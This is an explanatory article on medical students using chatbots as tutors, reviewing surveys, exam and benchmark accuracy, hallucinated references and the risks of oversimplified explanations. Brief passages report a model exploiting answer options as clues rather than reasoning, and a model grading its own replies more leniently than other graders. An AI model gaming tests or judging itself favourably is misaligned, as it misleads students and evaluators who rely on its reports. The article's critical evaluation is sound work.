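# Should general-purpose chatbots be used as medical tutors? Accuracy, references and the risk of plausible misinformation

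## What is a general-purpose chatbot, and how do medical students use one as a tutor?

A general-purpose chatbot is a chat program designed for any subject. The user types a question in ordinary language and gets a written answer within seconds. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, is the best known. Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude work in much the same way. Each runs on a large language model, a program that its maker trains on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then trains further to answer questions.

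Medical students now ask general-purpose chatbots for help they would once have sought from a lecturer, an older student or a textbook. They ask a chatbot to explain a mechanism in simpler words, summarise a disease, assess a practice answer or suggest a paper to cite. No medical school vets the replies. Whether students should rely on them depends partly on how chatbots produce them.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

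Suppose a student asks why the potassium in a patient's blood can fall dangerously during treatment for diabetic ketoacidosis, an emergency in which a lack of insulin lets acids build up in the blood. The correct answer is that insulin moves potassium from the blood into cells. The patient has usually already lost a lot of potassium in the urine, so the blood level can drop quickly once insulin treatment starts, and doctors have to monitor it and replace the lost potassium.

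A chatbot can answer a question without searching the web. The software splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns them into numbers. The model then calculates how likely each possible token is to come next. The software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Newer models also write out intermediate working in the same way before the answer.

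The model's "memory" is a very large set of numbers that training has adjusted to improve its predictions. The model cannot look up a fact in it as a student could in a textbook. Many texts mention insulin and potassium together and agree with each other, so the likely continuation is usually true. The model has much less training text about a rare syndrome, and no record of dose changes made after training ended. It also produces references from memory, combining names, a journal and a year that fit together plausibly, and the result may or may not match a real paper.

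Web search adds a stage that researchers call retrieval, which means fetching documents from the web or a chosen library for the model to use in its answer. The model writes a search query, a search engine returns pages, and the software adds passages from those pages to the text the model works from. The model then predicts token by token as before, but it can also draw on the passages, and the product attaches links to them.

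When a chatbot uses a search engine, its links nearly always lead to pages that exist. But a page may be a poor source, and the model still writes the sentence beside the link, so the sentence can contain claims that are not on the page. Students may not know whether the chatbot searched, because many products search automatically for some questions but not others. Researchers face the same problem, and a count of invented references from a chatbot with search off reveals little about the same chatbot with search on.

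In a survey response from early 2024, a Spanish medical student described ChatGPT as "just a language model used for speaking, not for retrieving information" (Cortés-Fraile, Suescun-Elizalde and García-Estañ, 2026, *Use and perception of artificial intelligence among Spanish medical students*). This was a fair description of the free version at the time. The student wanted someone to connect a chatbot to a medical teaching library, which is roughly the idea behind later specialised products such as OpenEvidence.

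A hallucination is a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact. In the potassium example, the hallucination might be that insulin moves potassium out of cells, so that blood levels rise during treatment. This reads as smoothly as the correct explanation, and a student who learned it would watch for high potassium instead of low potassium.

Hallucinations can also take the form of fabricated references, which are citations to publications that do not exist. In Alazzawi's *Uptake of Large Language Models by London Medical Students*, published in January 2026, eight of the 15 students interviewed raised the problem of fake sources. One described pasting a ChatGPT reference into a browser and finding that it did not exist.

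### What a medical tutor has to do

Medical students have to learn basic science, meaning how the body works and how disease and drugs change it. They also have to learn clinical reasoning, which means getting from a patient's symptoms and test results to a list of possible diagnoses and revising the list as more information comes in. They need to be able to appraise evidence, which means judging whether a study or guideline really supports a given treatment, and they need practical skills such as examining a patient. The UK Medical Licensing Assessment, which all final-year UK students have had to take since 2024/25, reflects this range by combining a written test of applied clinical knowledge with a practical assessment of clinical and professional skills.

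A good human tutor does more than explain. Given the potassium question, a tutor might first ask what insulin does to potassium and learn from the reply that the student has the direction backwards. The tutor then corrects the mistake, asks what the doctor should therefore measure, and names the guideline on replacing potassium so that the student can check the answer.

An ordinary chat is an adequate format for explanations. The chatbot will quiz students if they think to ask, but it can correct only the mistakes they type. A student who just reads an explanation and moves on doesn't reveal any misunderstanding. A typed conversation also can't show whether a student is examining an abdomen properly.

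### Who uses chatbots, and for what

*Medical Student Experiences With ChatGPT* (Xu, Speakman and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students at 14 US medical schools in late 2024. Among the 157 respondents who had used ChatGPT, the most common use was understanding complex concepts or terminology (74.5%), followed by exam preparation (61.1%) and creating study materials such as summaries and outlines (55.4%). Some also used it outside studying, with 42.7% generating lists of possible diagnoses and 21% getting help with writing clinical notes.

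Surveys of this kind depend on what people remember. Brody, Schwindt and colleagues (2026), in *AI Tool Use Among Osteopathic Medical Students*, tried to avoid this problem by using a diary. They texted students at two US campuses every three days for three weeks in spring 2025, asking how long they had studied and how much of that time involved AI. On average, AI accounted for 36 of 186 minutes, or 19%. Students in the clinical years used it for 31% of their study time, compared with 16% in the earlier years. The most common purpose was again to get simpler explanations of difficult concepts, at 75%. The researchers classed most of the use as passive, meaning that students accepted an explanation or summary without questioning it much.

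For *Examining Learning Resources Used by Year 5 Medical Students for UKMLA Preparation*, Sadiq, Gschwandtner and colleagues (2026) surveyed final-year students at Kent and Medway Medical School in the UK in April 2025, just after the written part of the licensing assessment. Of 31 respondents, 21 had used ChatGPT to prepare, and students who used AI tools did so mainly to get explanations of concepts and conditions. One heavy user's routine looks a lot like tutoring. The student took questions answered wrongly on PassMedicine, a commercial question bank, and asked ChatGPT to explain the right answers. For more detail, the student asked it to teach the topic to the standard of a UK final-year student. Another respondent called AI "basically like having your own tutor". However, ChatGPT ranked tenth of the 49 resources. Every respondent used PassMedicine, and 28 used it all the time.

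All 15 students interviewed in London used ChatGPT to summarise topics, 13 used it in place of a search engine, and five used it to practise taking a patient's history. Nine had learned new uses from friends, and nine thought it inadequate for questions about treatment guidelines. In the Spanish survey, 39% of those who listed their academic uses had used AI to find references, the use with the highest risk of fabrication.

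Nearly half of the ChatGPT users in the US survey said they cross-checked its answers half of the time or less. Respondents who rated their understanding of AI as moderate or better had about 2.3 times the odds of checking frequently, but the confidence interval was wide (1.08 to 4.97), so the true difference could be small.

It is harder to tell how many students use chatbots at all. The table also includes a survey from King Faisal University in Saudi Arabia, which AlAlwan and Lone (2026) carried out in 2025 and reported in *ChatGPT in medical education*.

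| Survey | Fieldwork | Who answered | Reported use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés-Fraile and colleagues | February–March 2024 | 508 students at 32 Spanish schools | 68% used AI for their studies |
| Xu and colleagues | August–December 2024 | 177 students at 14 US schools | 88.7% had used ChatGPT |
| Sadiq and colleagues | April 2025 | 31 of 64 final-year students at one UK school | 68% used ChatGPT for the exam |
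| Brody and colleagues | April–May 2025 | 71 of 1,332 students invited at two US campuses | 90% had used AI for study |
| AlAlwan and Lone | August–October 2025 | 328 students at one Saudi university | 97.6% had used ChatGPT |

An even more recent article in the Spanish medical publication Redacción Médica, *El 94% de los estudiantes de Medicina usa ChatGPT por mala gestión* (2026), cites a study for its figure that 94% of medical students use ChatGPT, and attributes this to procrastination. The headline gives neither a sample size nor a country, so it adds little to the surveys above.

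These are largely convenience samples, made up of whoever was easy to reach and willing to reply. They may well overstate use, because students who like ChatGPT have more reason to open a survey about it. The true share at Kent could be anywhere from 33%, if none of the 33 students missing from the results had used ChatGPT, to 84%, if all of them had. The US survey is even less reliable, with an estimated response rate of 2.3%. Its 157 users make up less than 2% of the students at the participating schools.

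One survey had a better response rate. *AI in medical and dentistry education* (Németh, Irandoust and Dávidovics, 2026) reports answers from 344 of roughly 600 students in Hungary and Norway in October 2024. Nearly all knew of ChatGPT, but most used AI tools occasionally rather than daily. Chatbot use is probably common among medical students in several countries, but the figures above 90% are poor estimates of how many use one, and they do not show how heavily students depend on it.

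*Saudi Medical Students' Perceptions and Attitudes of Integrating Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Aljamaan, Mubarak and colleagues, 2026) has the largest sample, 1,039 students across Saudi Arabia, but it measured different things: their access to chatbots and their opinions of them. Three-quarters could access one. Asked whether AI would be a more efficient and informative tutor than a human, 62.4% said no for basic science and 80% for clinical teaching. Only 40.4% knew that chatbots fabricate references. (The abstract gives 64% for this, but in the results table 64% is the share who saw fabrication as an obstacle to using chatbots in medical education.) The survey dates from October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, so opinions may have changed a good deal since.

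### Study modes

In 2025 the main chatbot makers added settings meant to make their products behave more like tutors. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) describes a version of ChatGPT that asks guiding questions, gives hints and checks understanding before moving on. According to Axios' *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* (2025), study mode reminds students who demand the answer that working it out is a better way to learn.

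Anthropic had introduced a similar learning mode for Claude in April 2025, at first only for universities. It later released the mode to everyone, according to Engadget's *Anthropic brings Claude's learning mode to regular users and devs*. Google's equivalent, Guided Learning, breaks problems into steps and uses open-ended questions to prompt discussion, according to the company's *Guided Learning in Gemini*.

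An ordinary chat would normally answer the potassium question by explaining the whole mechanism at once. A study mode might first ask what the student already knows about insulin and potassium, wait for a reply, and build from there. The reply would reveal the backwards idea, which an ordinary chat would not have addressed.

At launch, OpenAI's study mode used the ordinary model with custom system instructions, which are directions that the company writes and the software sends to the model along with the student's messages. OpenAI chose this approach because it could revise the instructions quickly, and accepted that it would lead to some inconsistent behaviour and mistakes. It planned to train the behaviour into its main models later. Google instead gave a family of models, LearnLM, further training for teaching, then built their abilities into Gemini.

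Study mode therefore changes how ChatGPT teaches much more than it changes how accurate it is. The model's errors can appear in hints as well as in explanations. OpenAI's help page, *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, warns that study mode can make mistakes and advises users to double-check important information, including information about health. It also says that study mode still sometimes gives direct answers and does not replace a teacher or tutor. Students can usually switch it off at any time, although some universities can require it for ordinary ChatGPT conversations on their accounts.

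### The case for chatbots as tutors

The fair comparison for a chatbot is often with the student's other options at the time, not with a good human tutor. A student revising late at night may have to choose between a chatbot, a search engine and giving up. Lecturers are busy, and one respondent to the Spanish survey complained that classes often leave out the reasons behind the facts, and said AI was good for explaining them. A chatbot that can give a sound explanation when the student needs it is useful, even if a consultant at the bedside would have explained it better.

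A chatbot is also always available. One London student used ChatGPT on a phone in clinic. A student can ask for the same explanation a fifth time without embarrassment, or practise an awkward question before putting it to a real patient. One of OpenAI's early testers spent three hours on a single concept in study mode and compared the tool to a tutor who never tired of questions. OpenAI chose that testimonial for a product launch, so it doesn't show how typical the experience was.

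Cost is another advantage. ChatGPT's free plan includes study mode, while many of the commercial exam resources students rely on are not free. Sadiq and colleagues warn that the expense can put poorer students at a disadvantage. A free chatbot should narrow that gap but probably won't close it, since the London students noted unequal access to the more advanced features.

Finally, a chatbot can pitch an explanation at the student's level, as when the Kent student asked for final-year standard, and give it in the student's own language. Google (2025) offers Guided Learning in every language the Gemini app supports. This could matter a lot at a school like Pécs in Hungary, which teaches in Hungarian, English and German and takes many students from Norway. A Norwegian student there can hear a lecture in English and go over it in Norwegian that evening. In Németh and colleagues' survey in Pécs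 and Oslo, which did not ask about this use, 65.1% of respondents agreed that AI had improved their understanding of complex concepts, but only 31.1% thought it had improved their academic performance.

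## How often do chatbots get medicine right?

Recent models usually answer more than 90% of multiple-choice medical exam questions correctly. But students mostly ask chatbots for explanations, and researchers know much less about how often those are correct.

### Exam scores since 2023

Researchers started giving ChatGPT medical exams within months of its release. In a test by Kung and colleagues, it answered more than half of the questions on the US licensing exam correctly. In *Examining the Performance of ChatGPT in Comprehensive Pre-Internship Exam*, Motaghi Niko, Karbasi and colleagues (2026) gave 195 questions from Iran's national exam to GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version at the time. They used the 3 May 2023 release, which could not search the web. It scored 68.6%, against a pass mark of 60%. The paper came out in January 2026, long after OpenAI had moved on to newer models.

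The German Progress Test Medicine shows improvement more clearly, because researchers have tested chatbots on it more than once. About 12,000 students at 19 universities in Germany, Austria and Switzerland take the test, which has 200 graduate-level questions. In 2023, Friederichs and colleagues found that ChatGPT answered roughly two-thirds of the questions in an earlier edition correctly. Meyer, Karay and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of DeepSeek-R1, ChatGPT (GPT-o3-mini), and Gemini 2.0 Flash*, tested three free chatbots in February and March 2025, with web browsing on. DeepSeek scored 96%, Gemini 94% and ChatGPT 92.5%, and the differences between them could be due to chance. Students averaged 35% on the same questions, but some were years away from graduating.

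The most widely used test is MedQA, a public set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) tested four models on 100 MedQA questions. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 92% correctly, GPT-5.5 94%, and Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash 96% each. These gaps are too small to rank the models. When Afrasyab shuffled the answer options, GPT-5.5's score rose to 98%.

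MedQA has been public since 2021, so a model's training data may include its questions and answers. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, warn that this can happen with any public test. A model could then score well by recalling answers it could not have worked out.

Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used new questions to avoid testing models on ones they had memorised. In late 2025 they had six leading models write 300 difficult questions in the style of US specialist exams, and found no matches in MedQA or other public question sets. The six models scored between 86% and 92%. Five doctors who answered 90 of the questions scored 85.6%. Memorisation therefore can't explain most of the models' high scores. But a panel of the same six models decided which questions were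 valid, so the exam probably left out questions on which the models share a mistaken belief.

| Source | When tested | Models | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motaghi Niko and colleagues | May 2023 version | GPT-3.5, no web search | 195 from Iran's national exam | 68.6% |
| Meyer and colleagues | February–March 2025 | Three free chatbots, browsing on | 200 from the German progress test | 92.5–96% |
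| Prem and colleagues | October–November 2025 | Six leading models | 300 new questions | 86–92% |
| Afrasyab | Published July 2026 | Four recent models | 100 from MedQA | 92–96% |

Students also ask chatbots for practice questions, and the quality of these varied by model in Prem and colleagues' study. Their panel accepted 95% of the questions that GPT-5.1 wrote, 92% of Gemini 3 Pro's and 83% of Claude Opus 4.5's, but only 46% of DeepSeek-V3.2's. The models did not differ significantly when answering exam questions, so a chatbot that answers questions well can evidently still write poor ones. The researchers had asked for extremely difficult questions, though, and ordinary revision questions would probably be better.

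### Right answers and sound explanations

An exam score measures how often a model chose the correct option, not whether its explanation was sound, but students learn from the explanation.

Two doctors on Meyer and colleagues' team looked at cases where the chatbots disagreed with the official answers. They found that all three chatbots, despite their high scores, sometimes gave highly plausible but wrong explanations. In one question, a patient had recurrent morning stiffness and enlarged finger joints, including those nearest the fingertips, but no redness or swelling. The official answer was rheumatoid arthritis, in which the immune system attacks the joints. DeepSeek and ChatGPT both answered arthrosis, usually called osteoarthritis in English, although it was not one of the options.

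The chatbots may well have had the better diagnosis. Osteoarthritis often enlarges the joints nearest the fingertips, while rheumatoid arthritis usually spares them and makes other joints swell. The paper gives only a short summary of the case, and the full question may have contained details that supported the other diagnosis. A student who relied on the chatbots to revise for this exam would have lost the mark either way, and would have needed to know both diseases quite well to see why.

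The chatbots also gave different explanations for how metamizole, a painkiller, in rare cases causes a severe loss of one type of white blood cell. ChatGPT mainly attributed the loss to antibodies, while DeepSeek and Gemini attributed it to direct damage to the bone marrow. The medical literature contains both explanations, so a student who asks only one chatbot could easily think the matter is settled.

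Meyer and colleagues did not count the faulty explanations, so their study can't show how often a right answer comes with one. There is a hint in the Iranian study, where 55 specialists gave GPT-3.5's responses an average accuracy rating of 4.23 out of 5, even though nearly a third of the answers were wrong according to the official key. In kidney medicine, GPT-3.5 got two of the six questions wrong and still averaged 4.5. Either the specialists disagreed with the key, or they found some of the wrong answers convincing.

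*Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* points out that a model can also reach the right diagnosis without properly considering the alternatives. Rao and colleagues at Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group, tested 21 general-purpose models for this weakness in 2025. They presented 29 standard cases in stages, and medical students scored the output at each stage against a reference manual, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. Every model got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time once it had all the information. However, Technology Networks' *AI remains lacking in clinical reasoning abilities* reports that the models did consistently badly at the earlier step of listing possible diagnoses to test. Students have to learn this step, so a chatbot that is weak at it is a poor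 example for them to follow.

There is much less evidence on how well chatbots interpret images such as X-rays and skin photographs. Wang, RW and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, reviewed 286 studies and found that 92% dealt only with text. High scores on image questions can also mislead. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-5 had to answer image questions from the text alone. It got 37.7% right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Its score fell to 20% when the researchers replaced the four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, so it had apparently been using the original wrong options as clues.

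### What happens when the right option disappears?

*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models reason their way to exam answers or recognise familiar patterns. The researchers took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician then checked that this was now the correct choice, which left 68 usable questions. The medical facts in each question stayed the same, so a model that had reasoned its way to the original answer should reject the remaining options once that answer was gone.

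In March and April 2025 they gave both versions to six models, without web search, and every model did worse on the changed version. DeepSeek-R1 lost 9 percentage points, o3-mini lost 16 and Llama 3.3 lost 38. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each lost between 26 and 37 points. (The paper's text and table give different figures for these three.)

Bedi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models depend partly on pattern matching. That is reasonable, but "none of the other answers" is an awkward option for anyone, because candidates normally choose the best answer available and here they have to be sure that every other option is wrong. No students or doctors took the changed questions, so it is unclear how many marks people would lose.

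Afrasyab has since tried a close variant on newer models, using 100 MedQA questions.

| Source | Model | Original questions | Right option removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedi and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 84% |
| Bedi and colleagues | o3-mini | 96% | 79% |
| Bedi and colleagues | Llama 3.3 | 81% | 43% |
| Afrasyab | Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 82% |
| Afrasyab | GPT-5.5 | 94% | 88% |
| Afrasyab | Grok 4.3 | 96% | 89% |
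| Afrasyab | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96% | 94% |

The newer models do better, but the two experiments are not quite comparable. Afrasyab told the models that the answer might not be on the list, which made the task easier. But Afrasyab also kept all 100 questions, including any with a second defensible option, so some of the choices counted as wrong may have been reasonable. On MedMCQA, another public question set, the same models picked a wrong option in 25% to 41% of cases.

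A student can accidentally create the same situation by asking "Is this drug's side effect due to A, B or C?" when the cause is D. A correct answer would reject all three.

### HealthBench and open questions

OpenAI's HealthBench tests free-text answers, so it is closer to what students do with chatbots. OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to create 5,000 realistic health conversations and about 48,000 grading criteria, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. The model being tested writes the next reply in a conversation. A second model, GPT-4.1, then scores the reply using that conversation's criteria, which add or subtract points.

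Suppose doctors had written three criteria for the potassium question. A reply might earn 10 points for saying that insulin moves potassium into cells and 5 for advising regular blood tests, and lose 8 for claiming that the blood level rises. A reply that explained the mechanism but left out the blood tests would earn 10 of the 15 points, or 67%, without containing an error. A HealthBench score can therefore be lowered by omissions as well as errors, so a score of 60 does not mean that 40% of the answers are wrong.

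OpenAI now recommends a harder version, HealthBench Professional, which covers how clinicians use chatbots. About a third of its examples come from doctors who were looking for the models' weaknesses, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. Replies written by doctors, who had unlimited time and web access, scored 43.7.

The newest OpenAI model does much better than that. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 64.7 for GPT-6 Astra, up from 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also lists scores for other companies' models: 60.9 for Claude Fable 5, 58.1 for Claude Fable 5.1, 56.4 for Claude Opus 5 and 52.1 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. It includes no Gemini 4 model.

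These scores have several problems, one of which is that they depend on the size of OpenAI's length penalty. The penalty is sensible, because long replies have more chances to satisfy the criteria. On HealthBench Professional, OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-6 Astra's replies averaged 3,185 characters, which lowered its score from 68.2 to about 64.7.

The results also depend on who runs the test. LLM Stats' *HealthBench Professional* lists a self-reported score of 66.0 for Claude Fable 5, about five points above its score in OpenAI's run and slightly above GPT-6 Astra's. OpenAI graded the Claude models with its own GPT-5.4. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is neutral, so the order of the top models is best treated as unknown.

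Afrasyab's main experiment shows how much the choice of grader can affect the results. It used 50 HealthBench conversations with the second half of the user's last message deleted, to test whether models would detect that information was missing. Four models then graded the replies. GPT-5.5 marked 14% of its own replies as overconfident, while the other three graders marked 30% of them on average. In a sample of 50 replies from all four models, the AI graders approved 66% to 84%, while two independent doctors approved 52% and 70%.

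The deletions cut many messages off in the middle of a word and left some still answerable, so the rates of overconfidence are rough estimates. This affects the comparison between graders less, because they all judged the same replies. The AI graders were generally more lenient than the doctors.

The original HealthBench may no longer distinguish well between the best models. OpenAI reported scores of 32.0 for GPT-4o and 59.8 for the later o3, before it began adjusting for response length. GPT-6 Astra's unadjusted score is 56.9. OpenAI may have changed other details of the test between these results, but it says that HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling" for the best models, where differences in score increasingly reflect chance and quirks of grading.

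Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) also used MedQA and HealthBench together to compare general-purpose models with specialised medical tools in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, and the general-purpose models did better. However, HealthBench tests advice to patients and clinicians, not whether an explanation would help a second-year student understand the kidney.

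### How many wrong answers would a student meet?

Suppose a chatbot answers 97% of questions correctly, which is near the top of the range in recent exam tests, and a student asks it 40 questions a day. If the questions are about as hard as exam questions, and each answer independently has a 3% chance of being wrong, the student would get an average of 40 × 0.03 = 1.2 wrong answers a day. The chance of at least one wrong answer on any given day is 1 − 0.97⁴⁰, or about 70%.

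| Accuracy | Wrong answers per day at 10 questions | Wrong answers per day at 40 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| 97% | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 99% | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Forty questions a day is a lot, because a student would have to ask more than one a minute in the 36 minutes a day that the US diary study found. At ten questions a day and 97% accuracy, a student would get a wrong answer roughly every three days.

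The estimate could be too high or too low. Many everyday questions, such as what the pancreas does, are easier than exam questions. But an explanation contains many statements. If it contains ten, and each independently has a 99% chance of being right, the whole explanation has only about a 90% chance of being free of errors. Some errors will be trivial, but others, such as reversing the effect of insulin on potassium, could mislead a student for years.

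A chatbot can also answer the same question differently on another occasion, as McKinney and colleagues note. Overall scores are fairly stable. When Afrasyab ran the changed MedQA questions five times, the results typically varied by only one or two percentage points. But a student who asks a question once gets only one of the possible answers.

### Where errors may cluster

Chatbots are probably wrong more often about rare diseases, recent changes in medicine and local rules, because their training included little or no text on them. Few studies separate out questions on these topics, so there is little direct evidence.

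The clearest example involves local rules. Motaghi Niko and colleagues describe a medical ethics question that depended on the age at which patients can consent to treatment. That age is 18 in Iran, where parents must consent for younger patients, and usually 16 in the UK. A chatbot trained mostly on English-language text could therefore give an answer that is correct in the UK but wrong in Iran.

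Language may have a similar effect. Meyer and colleagues cite a study of eye-medicine questions in which DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 81% in English to 86% in Chinese, while ChatGPT and Gemini each scored a few points lower in Chinese. The usual explanation is that DeepSeek had more Chinese text in its training data. Most published scores are for English, so they may not apply to students who use a chatbot in another language.

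The main reason to doubt chatbots on recent changes in medicine is that their training data ends at a set date, which for GPT-3.5 was September 2021. Web search should help if it finds the current version of a guideline.

The evidence on differences between specialties is weaker. GPT-3.5 got six of seven pharmacology questions right in the Iranian exam but only three of seven on lung disease, and with so few questions the gap could easily be chance. Meyer and colleagues found no significant difference between specialties, or between basic science and clinical questions. The chatbots they tested made only 8 to 15 errors each, so the study could have missed all but a large difference. DeepSeek and ChatGPT made more errors on longer questions, but this result stopped being significant once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

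A student therefore can't tell from a question's subject whether the answer is safe. It makes more sense to ask whether the answer depends on the country or could have changed in the past few years, both of which are often true of treatment guidelines.

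## What is lost when a chatbot simplifies a medical concept?

A chatbot's explanation can mislead a student even when most of it is true, because it may leave out the conditions under which it holds. Students often ask for simpler explanations. In both US studies of how students use chatbots, help with difficult concepts was the most common purpose. Good teachers also simplify, so the problem is to work out which details a beginner can safely do without.

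### Why simple explanations help

People can hold only a few new things in mind at once, and the demand that new material places on this capacity is called cognitive load. An experienced doctor recalls diabetic ketoacidosis as a single item, because practice has joined its parts into a schema, an organised body of knowledge in long-term memory. A first-year student has to hold insulin, acids, potassium and dehydration in mind separately, and may lose track of the first before reaching the last. An explanation that covers only insulin and potassium is small enough to learn, and the student can add the rest later.

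A schema can also be wrong. Suppose a chatbot shortens the potassium explanation to "patients with diabetic ketoacidosis are low in potassium". Their total body potassium is low, but the first blood test often shows a normal or high level because, without insulin, potassium moves out of the cells and into the blood. A student who learned the short version might distrust the test, or expect to give potassium straight away even when the blood level is already too high. Whatever the student learned later about treatment would build on the same mistake.

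Che and Liu (2026) reviewed 49 publications in *Guiding student use of generative AI in undergraduate pharmacology*. They write that a chatbot can help students who are lost in dense terminology by restating it in plain words, but that unreliable support can leave them with a misleading schema.

Some of the better evidence that readers like AI simplifications comes from patients. In *Patient-Friendly Simplifications of Outpatient Reports Using Large Language Models via Few-Shot Prompting*, patient representatives rated simplified medical reports without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The AI versions averaged 17.3 out of 20 and the human versions 15.0. A sports scientist also preferred the AI versions, but a geriatrician rated the two about equally. Readers may therefore value clarity that a doctor does not consider an improvement.

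In Németh and colleagues' survey, 65.1% of students agreed that AI had helped them understand complex concepts, but 75.3% found it hard to trust its accuracy fully. At least 40% must have held both views.

### How a simplification goes wrong

The simplest failure is leaving out an exception. "Give oxygen to a breathless patient" is usually good advice, but in some people with severe chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease, too much oxygen makes carbon dioxide build up in the blood.

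A chatbot can also generalise a finding beyond the patients in the study, for example by presenting a six-month result in teenagers as a general fact about a drug. It can also present a disputed step as settled, as when chatbots gave different causes for metamizole's effect on white blood cells. *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* reports that GPT-5 often overstated the strength of the evidence. Asked whether surgery to fix the shoulder blade in place helps people with muscular dystrophy to use their arms, GPT-5 answered "yes" when the correct answer was "no evidence". Its explanation acknowledged that there were no randomised trials, but a student who read only the "yes" would have missed that uncertainty.

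Analogies mislead students who take them too far. Teachers often compare a drug and its receptor, the molecule in the body that it acts on, to a key and a lock. This works well for explaining why a drug affects some tissues and not others. But a key either opens a lock or doesn't, whereas many drugs bind strongly to one receptor and weakly to another. A student who relied on the analogy would conclude that a drug made for one receptor can't affect a similar one.

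Che and Liu found related problems in explanations of how drugs work. These explanations may confuse which receptors a drug acts on, leave out how the body absorbs and removes the drug, or present every step in a chain of causes as equally well established. The review gives no figure for how often this happens, and Che and Liu did not formally assess the quality of the studies they included, so it is more useful for identifying possible errors than for estimating how common they are.

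### An example: beta-blockers and asthma

Beta-blockers are drugs that slow the heart and lower blood pressure by blocking beta receptors, which respond to adrenaline. Beta-1 receptors are found mainly in the heart and kidneys. Activating beta-2 receptors in the airways relaxes the surrounding muscle, which is how reliever inhalers for asthma work. Some beta-blockers, such as metoprolol, are "beta-1 selective", meaning they act mainly on beta-1 receptors.

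The following simplification is an illustration, not something a chatbot was observed to write:

- **Simple version:** Beta-1 selective blockers do not affect the lungs.
- **Accurate version:** Beta-1 selective blockers affect the airways less than non-selective ones do, but their selectivity is incomplete and weakens as the dose rises. In a patient with asthma they can still narrow the airways and make a reliever inhaler less effective.
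- **Question that exposes the gap:** What might happen if a patient with asthma takes a higher dose and then needs the inhaler?

A student who knows only the simple version would answer "nothing". The pharmacology in the accurate version comes from a similar teaching example by Che and Liu.

Selectivity weakens because binding depends on concentration. In the simplest model, the share of receptors a drug occupies is C ÷ (C + K), where C is the drug's concentration and K is the concentration at which it occupies half of them. A hypothetical drug might have a K 20 times higher for beta-2 receptors than for beta-1 receptors.

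| Concentration | Beta-1 receptors occupied | Beta-2 receptors occupied |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 5% |
| Ten times higher | 91% | 33% |

Raising the concentration tenfold less than doubles the share of beta-1 receptors occupied, but it multiplies the share of beta-2 receptors by seven.

The simple version also leaves out whether the patient should have a beta-blocker at all. Che and Liu's imaginary patient is 45, with asthma, high blood pressure and no heart disease. The 2024 European guideline recommends other drugs as the first treatment for such a patient, so even a correct account of the receptors would not be enough to choose a drug. But "never give beta-blockers to people with asthma" would also be too simple, because doctors may cautiously use a selective one when a heart condition calls for it.

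A safer simplification can be only a few words longer. A student who reads "Beta-1 selective blockers mostly spare the lungs, but less so at high doses" can tell that there is more to learn.

### Research summaries that claim too much

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) measured how often models overgeneralise research findings. The study compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific abstracts and articles. It tested the older models from January 2024 and the newer ones in March 2025.

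A conclusion counted as "generalised" if it described a result as true of a whole group without saying how many ("statins reduce heart attacks"), reported the result in the present tense, or turned it into a recommendation. Only 20% of the 100 original medical abstracts had such a conclusion.

| Model | Summaries with a generalised conclusion | When told not to introduce inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
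| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

ChatGPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were given only the plain request, scored 41% and 40%. Asking for accuracy worsened the results of every model that Peters and Chin-Yee tested this way except Claude.

One of the original studies found that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. Llama 3.3's summary described the drug as an effective and safe treatment option for young people with the disease. The summary left out the placebo comparison, the 26-week duration and the lack of effect on body mass index, all of which a student would need to judge how useful the drug is.

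Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries that experts had written for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). This does not mean that such conclusions were nearly five times as frequent, because odds ratios exaggerate differences when an outcome is common.

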